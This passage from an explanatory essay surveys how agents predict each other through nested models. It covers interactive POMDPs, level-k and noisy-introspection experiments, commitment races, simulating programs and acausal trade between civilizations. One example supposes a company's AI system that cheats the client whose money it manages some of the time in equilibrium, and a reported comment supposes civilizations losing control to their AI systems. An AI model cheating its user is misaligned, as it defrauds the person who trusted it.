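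Their example is a game with two doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10, and behind the other is a tiger. An agent that opens the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also give up 1 to listen for growls, which seem to come from the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door beats listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes it 85% sure, and two from the same side make it 97% sure.

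Now add a second agent facing the same doors. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and everything heard before that is worthless. A therefore needs to predict when B will open a door. That depends on what B has heard, and on when B expects A to open one. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call their solution an interactive POMDP. What A has to store depends on its level:

- At level 0, A stores only probabilities for where the tiger is. It treats B as noise, for instance as a 10% chance each turn that a given door opens by itself.
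- At level 1, A stores probabilities for combinations of the tiger's position and a level-0 model of B. Each model includes B's own probabilities for the tiger's position, along with B's possible actions, hearing and payoffs.
- At level 2, the models of B can contain level-0 models of A.
- At level l, A stores combinations of the tiger's position and models of B at any level up to l − 1.

The bottom of the hierarchy can be cruder still, such as a model of B that picks every action equally often.

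After each turn, A updates each of its models of B by working out what B would have done, what B might have heard, and how B's probabilities would have changed. If a model of B contains a model of A, A has to update that too. With M models at each level, a level-l agent has to solve on the order of Mˡ single-agent planning problems. If M is 10, that is about 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3.

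*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) calls this the "curse of nested reasoning" because it adds to the computation that planning already needs to handle many possible situations and long plans. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduce the computation due to the number of situations by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level, but the number of possible plans still grows.

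An agent of this kind doesn't need to know which equilibrium, if any, the others are playing. But it has no model of anyone as sophisticated as itself. When two level-3 agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is at level 2 or below. Their beliefs therefore lack the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's players needed, unless some simpler model happens to behave as the other agent does. Adding a level to both agents doesn't solve this problem.

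### What extra depth earns

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, measured the benefit of each level by having simulated agents play one another. In rock-paper-scissors, their order-0 agent expects its opponent to keep playing as it has before, and chooses its move accordingly. An order-1 agent predicts what an order-0 agent would do in the opponent's position, and responds to that. Each higher order adds another step of this reasoning. Agents also track how well each order has been predicting, and can fall back on a lower one.

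For each combination of learning speeds, the agents played 500 series of 20 games, usually against an opponent one order lower. A win counted as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Match | Result in rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|
| Order 1 against order 0 | Order 1 wins almost every game if both learn fast |
| Order 2 against order 1 | Order 2 wins by slightly less |
| Order 3 against order 2 | Order 3 wins by a small margin, and can lose to a slow learner |
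| Order 4 against order 3 | Usually, whichever agent learns faster wins |

Three moves allow only three different predictions, so this limit might have been specific to that game. De Weerd and colleagues tried a version with five moves, in which each move still loses to exactly one other. Third-order agents again gained only a little. The same general pattern appeared in two more games, one of which requires planning several rounds of bids. In all these games one side's gain is the other's loss. But *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) later found diminishing returns after the second order among agents that trade with each other, too.

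These results describe opponents whose depth is limited, and the aim against them is to be one level ahead. Camerer and colleagues calculated how much a player in past experiments would have earned by making the best reply to their model's predictions of human opponents. Depending on the set of games, the player would have earned between 7% and 40% more than people actually did. Best replies to the Nash equilibrium would have earned between 5% less and 6% more.

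### Why a long chain can differ from an endless one

A fixed limit would be harmless if the hundredth level hardly mattered. Sometimes it matters as much as the first. Here is Copycat with a countdown:

```
program CountdownBot(opponent, n):
    if n = 0:
        return cooperate
    return run opponent(CountdownBot, n - 1)
```

If both players submit this program and the count starts at 100, the innermost program cooperates and so do all the others. But an opponent could use the count to distinguish the real run from a simulation, by submitting a program that cooperates when n is below 100 and defects when n is 100. CountdownBot would simulate this program, find that it cooperates, cooperate in return, and get 0. GroundedFairBot avoids this because a simulated program can't infer from the coin tosses how many levels are above it.

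Repeated games have the same weakness when the players know which round is the last. Defecting in that round has no later consequences, so both players defect. Cooperating in the round before it then can't lead to cooperation in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Players can therefore defect in all hundred rounds of a game if they know when it ends, but may cooperate if they don't.

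Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows the same effect in what people know about each other. In a simplified version, Carol and Dan can each invest in a project. If conditions are good and both invest, each gains 2. Anyone who invests in any other case loses 3. Conditions are good one time in three, and only Carol learns whether they are. If they are good, Carol's computer automatically sends a message to Dan's. Dan's computer confirms it, Carol's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Carol and Dan each see how many messages their own computer has sent, then decide whether to invest.

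- If Carol's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad and Carol stays out.
- If Dan's has sent nothing, conditions are bad with probability 99.5%, so Dan stays out.
- If Carol's has sent one message, either that message got lost or Dan's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. In that case Dan stays out. Investing would therefore lose Carol about 0.5 on average, even if Dan invested in the other case.
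- If Dan's has sent one message, either it got lost, in which case Carol stays out, or Carol's next one did. The odds are the same, so Dan stays out too.

The same argument applies to each higher number of messages. When conditions are good, the computers exchange about 100 messages on average. Carol then knows that Dan knows that Carol knows, and so on for dozens of levels, that the project would pay, yet neither invests. If both could see directly that conditions were good, as the two people see the candle between them, investing together would be an equilibrium.

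Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that real players who saw the number 17 on their screens would hold back. Evidence from a similar chain supports this. Camerer and colleagues discuss an experiment by Sovik, in which two players could bet against each other on which of four equally likely states, A to D, was the true one. Player 1 learned only whether the state was in the pair A–B or the pair C–D. Player 2 could recognize A and D but could not tell B from C. Money changed hands only if both bet:

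| State | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 receives from player 2 | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |

Player 2 would never bet in state A, so player 1, knowing that the state is A or B, can only lose by betting. Player 2 should therefore refuse to bet when they know the state is B or C, and so player 1 should refuse when they know it is C or D. Yet 77% of players bet when they knew the state was A or B, 83% when it was B or C, and 53% when it was C or D. Most people did not take even the first step from player 2's refusal in A. This costs some of them money in a betting game, but in Rubinstein's game the same limit on reasoning could let people cooperate where perfect reasoners would not.

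In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that the problem is general. Suppose a player's beliefs leave several moves open, even if everyone is rational, everyone knows this, and so on. For each of those moves, some other set of beliefs makes it the only rational one, yet is almost identical to the first set through 100 levels, or any other finite number. The theorem requires that, for each move, some conceivable payoffs would make it best whatever the others did. So if A and B prefer different deals out of two, no finite list of their beliefs about each other is sure to settle which deal they should act on, and a level-k agent gets an answer only because of what it assumes at level 0.

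The theorem doesn't apply when only one move is rational, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second paper that year, Weinstein and Yildiz identified games in which distant levels are safe to ignore. In these games, a change in what a player expects of the others always changes that player's best move by a smaller amount, and the influence of the levels above k shrinks exponentially as k grows. In the guessing game, for example, each level multiplies any difference by 2/3, so all the levels beyond the tenth can together change a choice by less than 2. Whether A and B can stop at a fixed depth therefore depends more on the bargain between them than on their computing power.

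### Committing first

An agent can also make itself the bottom level by fixing its choice without predicting the other agent. If A does this, only B has to predict, so the chain has one link. Someone who submits Copycat before the other player has chosen a program is in this position, because the second player does best by cooperating.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI system manage it. If the system is honest, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it cheats, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses everything. Alice would accept if the chance of cheating were below 20%, but if she trusts the company, it gains more by cheating. So in every Nash equilibrium, Alice keeps the money in the bank.

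Now suppose that Alice can spend $7,000 to simulate the system and learn exactly what it will do. In a new equilibrium Alice simulates it 5/6 of the time and otherwise trusts it blindly, and the system cheats 7% of the time. The two rates hold each other in place:

- Cheating succeeds only when Alice trusts blindly, so it earns the company $150,000 × 1/6 = $25,000 on average, the same as honesty.
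- Simulating saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, which is worth exactly the $7,000 it costs.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the price of simulation halves, the system cheats half as often, but Alice simulates as often as before, because that rate depends only on what the company could gain by cheating. The old equilibrium, in which Alice doesn't deal with the company, also remains.

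Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation makes a better outcome possible for both players in almost any game where lack of trust is the only obstacle. In other games it can hurt the player who simulates. In this one, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses down and gets 2. But if the row player is sure to simulate the column player, the column player gains the advantage of moving first. It can choose right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer with up, which gives the row player only 1.

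Simulation can even hurt both sides. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two potential business partners, one of whom would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If the other could simulate that partner choosing the password, the partnership would never begin.

How much the first mover gains also depends on what the predictor can see. In another of Cooper and colleagues' versions of the money-sending game, player 2 returns 4 of the 6 if fair and 2 if greedy. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation reveals the other player's actual move, including the result of any coin toss. Player 1 would then send the money only when player 2 was about to be fair, so player 2 could get at most 2. But if player 1 can see only the odds, player 2 can commit to being greedy just under half the time. Sending the money is then worth slightly more than 3 to player 1, and player 2 averages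 almost 3, which is nearly all the profit from the exchange. Cooper and colleagues get roughly the same split from programs that simulate each other in both directions over many levels. Programs limited to a single simulation can't keep player 1 sending while player 2 randomizes.

### Commitment races

If committing first is such an advantage, both sides will want to do it. The two deals described earlier split the gains 5 to 2, one in favor of A and the other in favor of B. If A commits to its favorite and B predicts this, B does best to accept 2. But B can also commit to its own favorite, and if both commit, both get nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019).

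Knowing what the other side will do also becomes a disadvantage. If A predicts B before committing and finds that B has already committed, A's best reply is to accept 2. If A had not predicted B, B might have given way instead. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought much about the other or about which commitments are wise.

A rough calculation shows the cost. Suppose that A and B each commit with probability r, that an uncommitted agent gives way to a committed one, and that two uncommitted agents randomize as before and average about 1.4. Committing and waiting are equally good when

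5(1 − r) = 2r + 1.4(1 − r)

which gives r of about 64%. Both then commit 41% of the time and get nothing, and each averages about 1.8. Either would have done better by agreeing to the other's favorite deal from the start.

Moving first may be less of an advantage against opponents who reason only a few steps. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) applies the model of Camerer and colleagues to two firms that can each fix their output early or wait. In the textbook solution, the firm that moves first produces a lot and the other cuts back. This outcome cannot occur in the model when the average number of thinking steps is realistic. A firm that moves first then produces more than it would if both moved together, but less than the textbook leader.

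One reply to Kokotajlo is that an agent can commit to a rule instead of a demand. Two players who both rush to submit GroundedFairBot don't clash, because each program's move depends on the other's. This works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players want the same cooperative outcome. Committing to a rule doesn't help A and B choose between their two deals, since each could commit to a rule that cooperates only on the deal it prefers.

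In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that commitment races arise only among agents who give in too easily. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide, and the first commits to demanding 6 when the second thinks 5 is fair. The second agent can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding 6 instead of 5, however early it commits. The second agent also loses something by sometimes refusing, but less than if it refused every time.

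This removes the reward for greed if the agents agree on what is fair. If each thinks it deserves 6, each sees the other's fair share as 4 and accepts a demand for 6 at most two thirds of the time. At least a third of their bargains then fail, although neither is trying to exploit the other. The policy of refusing also can't deter a first agent that committed before thinking about how others would respond.

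A and B never see each other act, so for them committing first means settling on a choice without modeling the other, rather than acting at an earlier date. This is useful only if the other agent models the committing agent correctly. A civilization might be easiest to predict while it is young and simple, and it could bind its future self then, but it would be making its most lasting decisions when it knew least.

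## Using cruder models at deeper levels

An agent can use less detail at each deeper level, rather than modeling every level in full and then stopping. A might study B closely, form a rough idea of what B expects A to do, and make only a vague guess about anything deeper. This is safe if errors at the deeper levels barely affect A's final choice.

### When deep errors fade

Suppose that A and B can each give the other any percentage of their star's output, and that both follow the same rule. The table below compares three rules. Under all of them 40% is a consistent outcome, because an agent that expects to receive 40% also gives 40%. A starts from a guess that the A at depth 4 gives 42%, which is slightly too high, and works outward from there:

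| Depth | Give 20 plus half of what you expect | Give what you expect | Give twice what you expect, minus 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the guess) | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 42 | 48 |
| 1 | 40.25 | 42 | 56 |
| 0 (A's real choice) | 40.1 | 42 | 72 |

Let L be the most that a reply can change when the prediction behind it changes by 1. An error at depth d then changes A's real choice by at most Lᵈ times the size of the error. Under the first rule L is 1/2, so the error of 2 shrinks to 2 × (1/2)⁴, or about 0.1. Under the second rule L is 1 and the error never fades. Under the third L is 2 and the same error grows to 32. In the guessing game L was 2/3. If A and B react with different strengths, errors fade when the product of their two factors is below 1, so a weak reaction from B can offset a strong one from A.

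The condition also limits how quickly the models can get worse. If A's model at depth 1 is off by e₁, its model at depth 2 by a further e₂, and so on, the total error in A's choice is at most

L e₁ + L² e₂ + L³ e₃ + …

If L is 1/2 and the errors start at 1 and grow by 50% at each level, the total is still only 2. If the errors double at each level, every level adds another 1/2 and the total grows without limit.

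If we treat the agents' moves as probabilities, Copycat's L is 1, so the innermost guess fully determines its move. GroundedFairBot copies its opponent only with probability 1 − ε, so its L is 1 − ε and the guess matters less with each added level. If ε is 0.1, changing A's guess at depth 50 changes its chance of cooperating by at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percentage point.

### Noise that grows with depth

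Best replies are harder to handle because they can jump from one move to another when a prediction crosses some threshold. *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (Goeree and Holt, 2004) smooths out these jumps with a model meant for games that people play only once. Each player reasons about what the other will do, what the other expects, and so on, but every step is noisy, and deeper steps are noisier. *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game* (Goeree, Louis and Zhang, 2016) compares this to chess, where the board gets harder to picture with each further move ahead.

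For a choice between two options, suppose the first is worth D more than the second. A player then picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−D/μ))

where μ is the amount of noise. At μ = 0 this is a best reply, and as μ grows it approaches a coin toss. The model requires that μ never fall from one depth to the next and that it eventually grow without limit.

The two deals that A and B had trouble choosing between, each worth 5 to one side and 2 to the other if both act on it, make a good test. If B acts on its own favorite with probability p, A's favorite is worth 5(1 − p) to A and the other deal is worth 2p, so D is 5 − 7p. Suppose μ is 1 for the real agents and doubles at each depth:

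| Depth | Noise μ | Chance of acting on its own favorite | Most that an error of 10 percentage points here can change A's real choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 62% | 17.5 points |
| 2 | 4 | 57% | 15.3 points |
| 3 | 8 | 54% | 6.7 points |
| 4 | 16 | 52% | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 32 | 51% | 0.2 points |

In this game L is at most 7/(4μ). L starts above 1, so an error at depth 1 can grow before it reaches A's choice, but L falls toward zero as noise rises with depth, so the deepest levels have little effect on that choice. The model therefore arrives at the same answer wherever the reasoning starts. Goeree and Holt prove that such an answer always exists and is unique, even in games with several Nash equilibria.

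The answer still depends heavily on the noise. In the table, where μ starts at 1, A and B act on the same deal 45% of the time and average about 1.6 each. If μ starts at 1/16, each almost always insists on its own favorite. If it starts at 1/32, each almost always gives way. They get nearly nothing in both cases. Economists can estimate μ from people's behavior in a laboratory, but A has no such data on B.

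Evidence from people supports part of the model. In a game that Arad and Rubinstein devised in 2012, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly 1 less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. Goeree and colleagues put the ten amounts in a row of boxes and gave the bonus to a player whose box was immediately to the left of the other's. In one version, the amounts from left to right ran from 19 down to 11, then 20. A level-1 player should then take the 11, and only a level-9 player should take the 19.

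Many people took the 19 anyway. It is worth only 1 less than the 20 and wins the bonus if the other player takes the 18, so it is a sensible choice for someone who expects others to be erratic. When the experimenters asked players to predict the others' choices, most spread their predictions over three to seven boxes.

The experiment involved 144 students. Goeree and colleagues fitted several models to the standard version of the game and used them to predict choices in five other versions. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0% meant no better than chance and 100% meant matching the actual frequencies. Noisy introspection scored 81%, and the best level-k model scored 60%. Every level-k model predicted the players' beliefs about each other worse than chance.

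But a noisy equilibrium, in which everyone makes mistakes and correctly predicts the others' mistakes, did almost as well, with 79%. The version of noisy introspection tested also kept the noise constant for some number of steps and then switched to pure randomness. So the experiment is good evidence that people allow for each other's mistakes, but it didn't test whether their noise rises gradually with depth.

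### Running out of information

An agent may also have to simplify because it knows nothing more. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, build this into a method for robots that must coordinate without a fixed plan. A robot starts with its own payoffs for every combination of actions. It then lists one or more models of each other agent, with a probability for each. A model can take three forms:

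- A rational agent, with payoffs and models of its own.
- Something that doesn't reason, such as a piece of furniture, which the robot predicts from physics or from what the thing is for.
- A "no-information" model, which makes every action equally likely.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that the nesting of models has to end because no agent has infinite information about others. Once an agent's information runs out, all deeper levels would treat every possibility as equally likely, so the no-information model can replace them.

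In their example, robot 1 can collect information from a low point, where it is worth 2, or a high point, where it is worth 4. Robot 1 loses 1 by going to the low point, 2 by going to the high point, and nothing by staying put. Robot 2 has the same options, but with the losses for the two points swapped. Both robots benefit from whatever either one learns, but a second observation from the same point adds nothing. Trees stand between robot 2 and the high point, and robot 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that robot 2 can see that point. Robot 1 has no idea what robot 2 expects, so it uses the no-information model for those expectations.

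- If robot 2 can't see the high point, it thinks robot 1 is equally likely to go to the low point or stay put. Staying put is then worth 1 to robot 2 and going to the low point is worth 0, so it stays put.
- If robot 2 can see the high point, it gives each of robot 1's three options a chance of 1/3. The high point is then worth about 3.7, staying put 2, and the low point 1.3, so it goes to the high point.
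- Robot 1 therefore expects robot 2 to go to the high point with probability 10% and otherwise to stay put. For robot 1, the high point is worth 2, the low point 1.4, and staying put 0.4. It goes to the high point.

The guess at the deepest level, that robot 1 chooses at random, was wrong. A robot 2 that could see the high point and foresaw robot 1 going there would have kept away. But the mistake is harmless, because the high point is robot 1's best choice as long as robot 2 has less than a 25% chance of going there. If the trees were thinner and robot 2 had a 50% chance of seeing the high point, robot 1 would go to the low point based on the same guess, which would be a mistake if robot 2 actually expected robot 1 at the high point. When there are only a few distinct options, an error at depth 2 tends either to have no effect on the decision or to change it entirely.

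When options are treated as equally likely, their probabilities also depend on how one lists them. In the example, staying put has a chance of 1/2 on one list and 1/3 on the other, although robot 1 knows equally little in both cases. The problem is worse for A and B, who may run out of information at depth 1. If A then models B as acting at random, A has no reason to do B a favor.

### Using a stored result

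*Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality* (Vidal and Durfee, 1995) lets an agent decide which of its nested models are worth working out. The agent starts by assuming that everyone else acts at random. For each model it hasn't worked out, it substitutes a stored record of what agents did in similar situations and checks whether its own best move would change. It works the model out properly only if the expected gain from changing its move is greater than what it would lose by taking the time.

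The agent doesn't look for models that predict a higher payoff, because it would then avoid models that might predict a bad outcome, and ignoring another agent's plans doesn't stop them. In a test where four predators had to surround a prey on a grid, the predators did nearly as well as with full models while working out about a tenth as many models. The stored results were also crude, treating all distances above two squares as the same, which reduced about 410 billion possible situations to roughly 3,000.

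The same substitution could keep simulations of civilizations from nesting. When the simulated B turns to its own simulation of A, A can supply a result from somewhere else, as one commenter suggested in reply to a 2023 post by Critch. For example, A could tell the simulated B that A cooperates, see what B does, and check that its own reply to B really is to cooperate. If it is, A has found a fixed point with a single simulation. It still has to hope that B settles on the same one. (Vidal and Durfee filled the predators' table in advance by running nested models three or four levels deep, and all the predators used the same kind of model.)

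In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) argues that trade through simulation is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. Heinen is criticizing Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed*, which moves from the two players in separate rooms to superintelligences in separate universes that simulate one another, negotiate, and adopt a compromise between their values.

Heinen argues that a perfect simulation of a universe would be just like a real universe, and so would be one. If, as Alexander assumes, real universes cannot communicate, then a superintelligence could not observe its own simulation, and so could not trade.

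This argument doesn't work, because a simulation can be just like a distant universe without being cut off from A. A's copy of B runs on A's own computers, so A can read the results without any signal from the real B. Heinen adds that whatever A sees would change what A does next. This is a difficulty, since the simulated B would need a model of A that changed in the same way. But it is the same regress again, and a fixed point, a proof or a random stop can deal with it.

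The argument about imperfect simulations is stronger. Small errors build up until the simulation and the original are out of sync, and A could never compare the two to check. A simple civilization would also fall behind when it simulated a more complex one. A limit on complexity would prevent this, but Heinen points out that civilizations could agree on a limit only through the kind of trade that the limit is supposed to make possible.

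This is a serious problem for Alexander's superintelligences, whose negotiations have to stay synchronized. A and B each have to predict only one decision, and they can take as long as they like if they finish before they have to act. A's model of B can be wrong about B's weather, its history and most of its inhabitants if these errors don't affect what B does with its star. They might affect it if B's decision depended on a chance political event.

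A simple agent can also sometimes predict a more complicated process without running it. In the discussion of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch 2026), Critch gives a short program as an example:

```
n = 0
while n < 1000:
    n = n + 3
print(n)
```

The program prints 1002. Most people work this out by looking for the first multiple of 3 that is at least 1000, without ever thinking of 501, the value n has halfway through the run. Critch expects civilizations to predict one another mostly by this kind of reasoning, because it takes much less computation than simulation.

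The shortcut exists because n follows a simple rule. Cryptographers write programs for which nobody knows a shortcut, and it is unclear how much of a civilization's behavior could be predicted with one. One commenter on the 2023 post suspected that simulation would sometimes be worthwhile, because each method of prediction has diminishing returns. A civilization would therefore probably use several methods, running some simulations even if it learned more by reasoning. The commenter also noted that simulations can influence causal decision theorists, as they do in recursive joint simulation.

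### Small contracts

A and B could both consult something simple instead of simplifying their models of each other. Vladimir Nesov proposed this in an online discussion of acausal trade, using the term "contract" for a small computation that both agents allow to influence what they do. Laws, social norms and moral principles are familiar examples. Each controls a narrow part of many people's behavior, so people can coordinate without modeling each other's whole minds.

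The regress disappears because the contract contains no model of either agent. A and B each run the contract to learn what it prescribes for both of them, and they get the same result because the output doesn't depend on who runs it or why. Unlike a pair of CliqueBots, two agents that share a contract can differ in every other respect.

The other participant in the discussion asked how A could know that a "giant messy agent" would follow the contract, instead of laughing at A for wasting resources on it. A and B can't check what the other has signed and delivered, as people who deal with each other repeatedly can. A cheater can even exploit a contract's simplicity by running it to find out what A will do and then ignoring it.

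Nesov replied that the contract itself should work out who follows it. It would reason about a whole class of possible agents, not one particular B, and its instructions could depend on how many of them were likely to take part. An agent would follow many such contracts at once and give each some influence. The other participant found this too abstract, and it leaves the original question open. To estimate how many agents follow it, the contract would need evidence about them, and A has no more of that evidence than before.

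The same participant suggested starting with a small agent, simple enough for others to understand, that commits itself to returning favors when it is older. A, which is larger, predicts this commitment and does its part. The small agent then grows until it can model A, confirms that A did its part, and returns the favor. Neither has to predict an agent more complex than itself. But the small agent has to make the commitment while it still understands very little, which was also the problem with committing first.

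### Norms that most civilizations would recognize

In Critch's 2023 argument, A doesn't need to find out what a particular partner wants if it can work out what civilizations in general would approve of, because many of them might then reward A at once. Critch thinks this is roughly what moral philosophers have been doing all along. The reasoning refers to itself, since it concerns what reasoners like A would conclude, but Payor's lemma shows that such reasoning can come to an end. Critch suggests that one likely shared norm is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing a boundary without the consent of whoever is on the other side. Boundaries in this sense include cell membranes, fences, firewalls and national borders.

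The 2026 essay makes the idea more precise using Schelling points, which are answers that stand out enough for people to converge on them without communicating. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a time or place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch applies this to moral questions such as "Is stealing good or bad?" In a population of separate beings who all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer, the answer that most of them give is the Schelling answer for that population. If the population includes every kind of successful civilization, Critch calls it the cosmic Schelling answer.

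For stealing, Critch argues as follows:

- Any group needs some stable expectations about who controls what. Stealing upsets them, so it is easy to imagine a civilization that holds that stealing is bad.
- A civilization that holds that stealing is good is hard to imagine, because its members would spend so much on guarding their resources.
- This difference is easy to notice, and easy to expect others to notice.
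- Beings who are trying to agree will therefore answer "bad".

In the last step, a small lead grows, unlike the errors at the start of this section, which fade. Once an answer is even slightly more likely than its rival, everyone who wants to match the others has a reason to choose it, so L is above 1 near an even split. This helps if A's first impression favors the right answer, because A doesn't need an accurate estimate of what others think. If it favors the wrong answer, further reasoning only makes A more confident in it.

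Critch gives an example of how that could happen. Suppose 10% of the population would call something good for a simple reason, 20% would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to find. We would see only the two simple reasons and might guess "bad", although 80% would answer "good".

The answer that stands out also depends on who is answering. A commenter who had lived in Paris thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. The same commenter asked an AI model the question and got the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that stealing would be an important idea for many civilizations. People who work with AI coding agents routinely shut them down and take back their resources. In a civilization made up entirely of agents serving one central intelligence, the members might regard this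 as efficient, or never think about it.

Another commenter objected that a civilization could split Critch's question in two and answer that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that groups are themselves members of larger groups, which also do better without theft. That reply is weaker for civilizations that can never meet. If one exploits another, no larger society suffers in a way that could slow the exploiter's growth, so it is hard to see how civilizations that don't exploit others would come to outnumber the rest. Critch expects the right notion of causation to cover such cases too, but has not worked this out.

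Even a correct cosmic Schelling answer would not tell A what B will do. Critch separates recognizing a norm from following it, and describes communities where everybody knew the expected answer about sex before marriage was "bad" and most people had it anyway. Critch's reason for following the norms is that doing so makes a civilization a more attractive partner. B has that reason only if it believes others can predict whether it follows them, which is what A and B were trying to establish. One commenter on the 2023 post was entirely unconvinced that dealings between distant civilizations would come down to ordinary norms. Another expected that many of these civilizations would have lost control to AI systems they had built, which would make the norms even harder to guess.

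Broad norms also settle few details. One of Critch's examples, "Trade that benefits both sides is good," would lead A and B to make a deal, but wouldn't determine which of the two. One commenter asked why civilizations wouldn't skip norms and merge their goals into a single shared one. Critch answered that they would first need to agree on how to merge them, for instance by maximizing the sum of their payoffs or the product. Neither rule would help A and B choose, because both deals have a sum of 7 and a product of 10.

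## How much computation nested models use

How much computation agents need to predict each other depends on how they end the regress. For programs, we can count how many times one program has to run another.

### A chain of two programs

When two GroundedFairBots meet, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε. The real program therefore sets off

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε

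simulations on average. That is 9 when ε is 0.1, 99 when it is 0.01, and 999 when it is 0.001. A player has to weigh the cost of a longer chain against what a larger ε gives away to programs that always defect. If each simulation costs c in payoff, and a small fraction p of opponents always defect, the best ε is roughly √(c/p). With c at 0.0001 and p at 1%, this gives an ε of about 0.1.

In their 2026 interview, Filan told Oesterheld that the long chain seemed wasteful. Two proof-based programs need only one argument, whose length doesn't depend on ε, although a blind search may go through an enormous number of texts before finding it. Oesterheld agreed that with a low ε the programs go back and forth for a long time "without getting anything out of it".

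Oesterheld suggested that a compiler, the software that turns a program's text into something a machine can run, could avoid most of this computation by examining both programs first. If it detected that they only simulate each other until one stops at random, it could draw the stopping depth directly from the right probabilities, take the move that the program at that depth makes without simulating its opponent, and apply each program's response in turn. Two GroundedFairBots don't need even this, because they cooperate at whatever depth the chain stops. The compiler would only have to recognize a few common patterns in the programs' code, as ordinary compilers do, rather than search for proofs in general. But an opponent built from a large neural network might not contain a pattern it could recognize.

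The amount of computation already matters in small contests. Filan once entered a tournament in which programs had to be short, and the organizers disqualified any that took too long to run. Filan recalls that under these limits, crude checks on the opponent's text were better than nothing.

### Larger groups and caching

The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed for larger groups do far more work, because each one looks at every earlier round and runs every player in it, including itself. Let R(T) be the total number of runs, counting the real one, when the shared random sequence sets the depth at T. A program at depth limit 0 acts at once, so R(0) = 1. With n players,

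R(T) = 1 + n × [R(0) + R(1) + … + R(T − 1)]

Subtracting the same formula for T − 1 shows that each extra level multiplies the total by n + 1, so

R(T) = (n + 1)ᵀ

Three players at depth 5 need 4⁵ = 1,024 runs for a single decision. At depth 20 they need about 1.1 trillion. When ε is 0.1, about one game in eight reaches a depth of at least 20.

Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. Every program that simulates player 2 in round 3 gives it the same input, so it gets the same answer. Caching means storing the result of a computation instead of repeating it when it comes up again. With caching, the program runs each of the n players once in each of the T earlier rounds, and then acts:

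nT + 1

For three players at depth 5, that is 16 runs instead of 1,024, and at depth 20 it is 61 instead of a trillion.

Both counts agree with Cooper and colleagues, who note that the number of simulations grows by a factor of at least n per level, although only n of them are distinct at each time step. They also prove that without caching, the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2, even though the programs are certain to halt. The exact count gives a stronger result when all the programs use the same ε, because the average of (n + 1)ᵀ is then infinite unless ε is above n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 for three players. With caching, three players need 28 runs on average at an ε of 0.1. The strategy must also read the record of earlier rounds, so if reading time is proportional to the record's length, the total work grows with the square of the depth.

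Caching can't fix the simpler three-player program, which simulates both opponents and halts in only one game out of nine. Each simulation uses its own coin tosses, so any two runs may differ. Raising ε to exactly 1/2 makes the program certain to halt, but its expected running time is still infinite.

When players have only private random sequences, each program can reuse results within its own tree, but not results from other players' programs. Reuse also doesn't help a player who wants two independent samples of an opponent, as player 1 did in the game of sending money, because the second run needs fresh random numbers.

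| How the regress ends | Simulated runs behind one decision |
|---|---|
| Comparing texts (CliqueBot) | 0 |
| Finding a proof (FairBot) | 0, but the program has to search for the proof |
| Supplying the nested result from elsewhere | 1 |
| Fixed depth k, two players | k |
| Random stop, two players, ε = 0.1 | 9 on average |
| Shared random sequence, three players, ε = 0.1, no caching | Infinite on average |
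| The same with caching | 27 on average |
| Joint simulation of two players, s = 0.9 | 18 on average, which serve both players |

### Why nesting divides a budget

When A simulates B, and the simulated B simulates A, A's computer carries out every step at every depth. The inner model therefore uses part of the computation that A set aside for the outer one. If A gives the simulated B a more powerful computer, either A has to do more computation or the simulated B runs more slowly.

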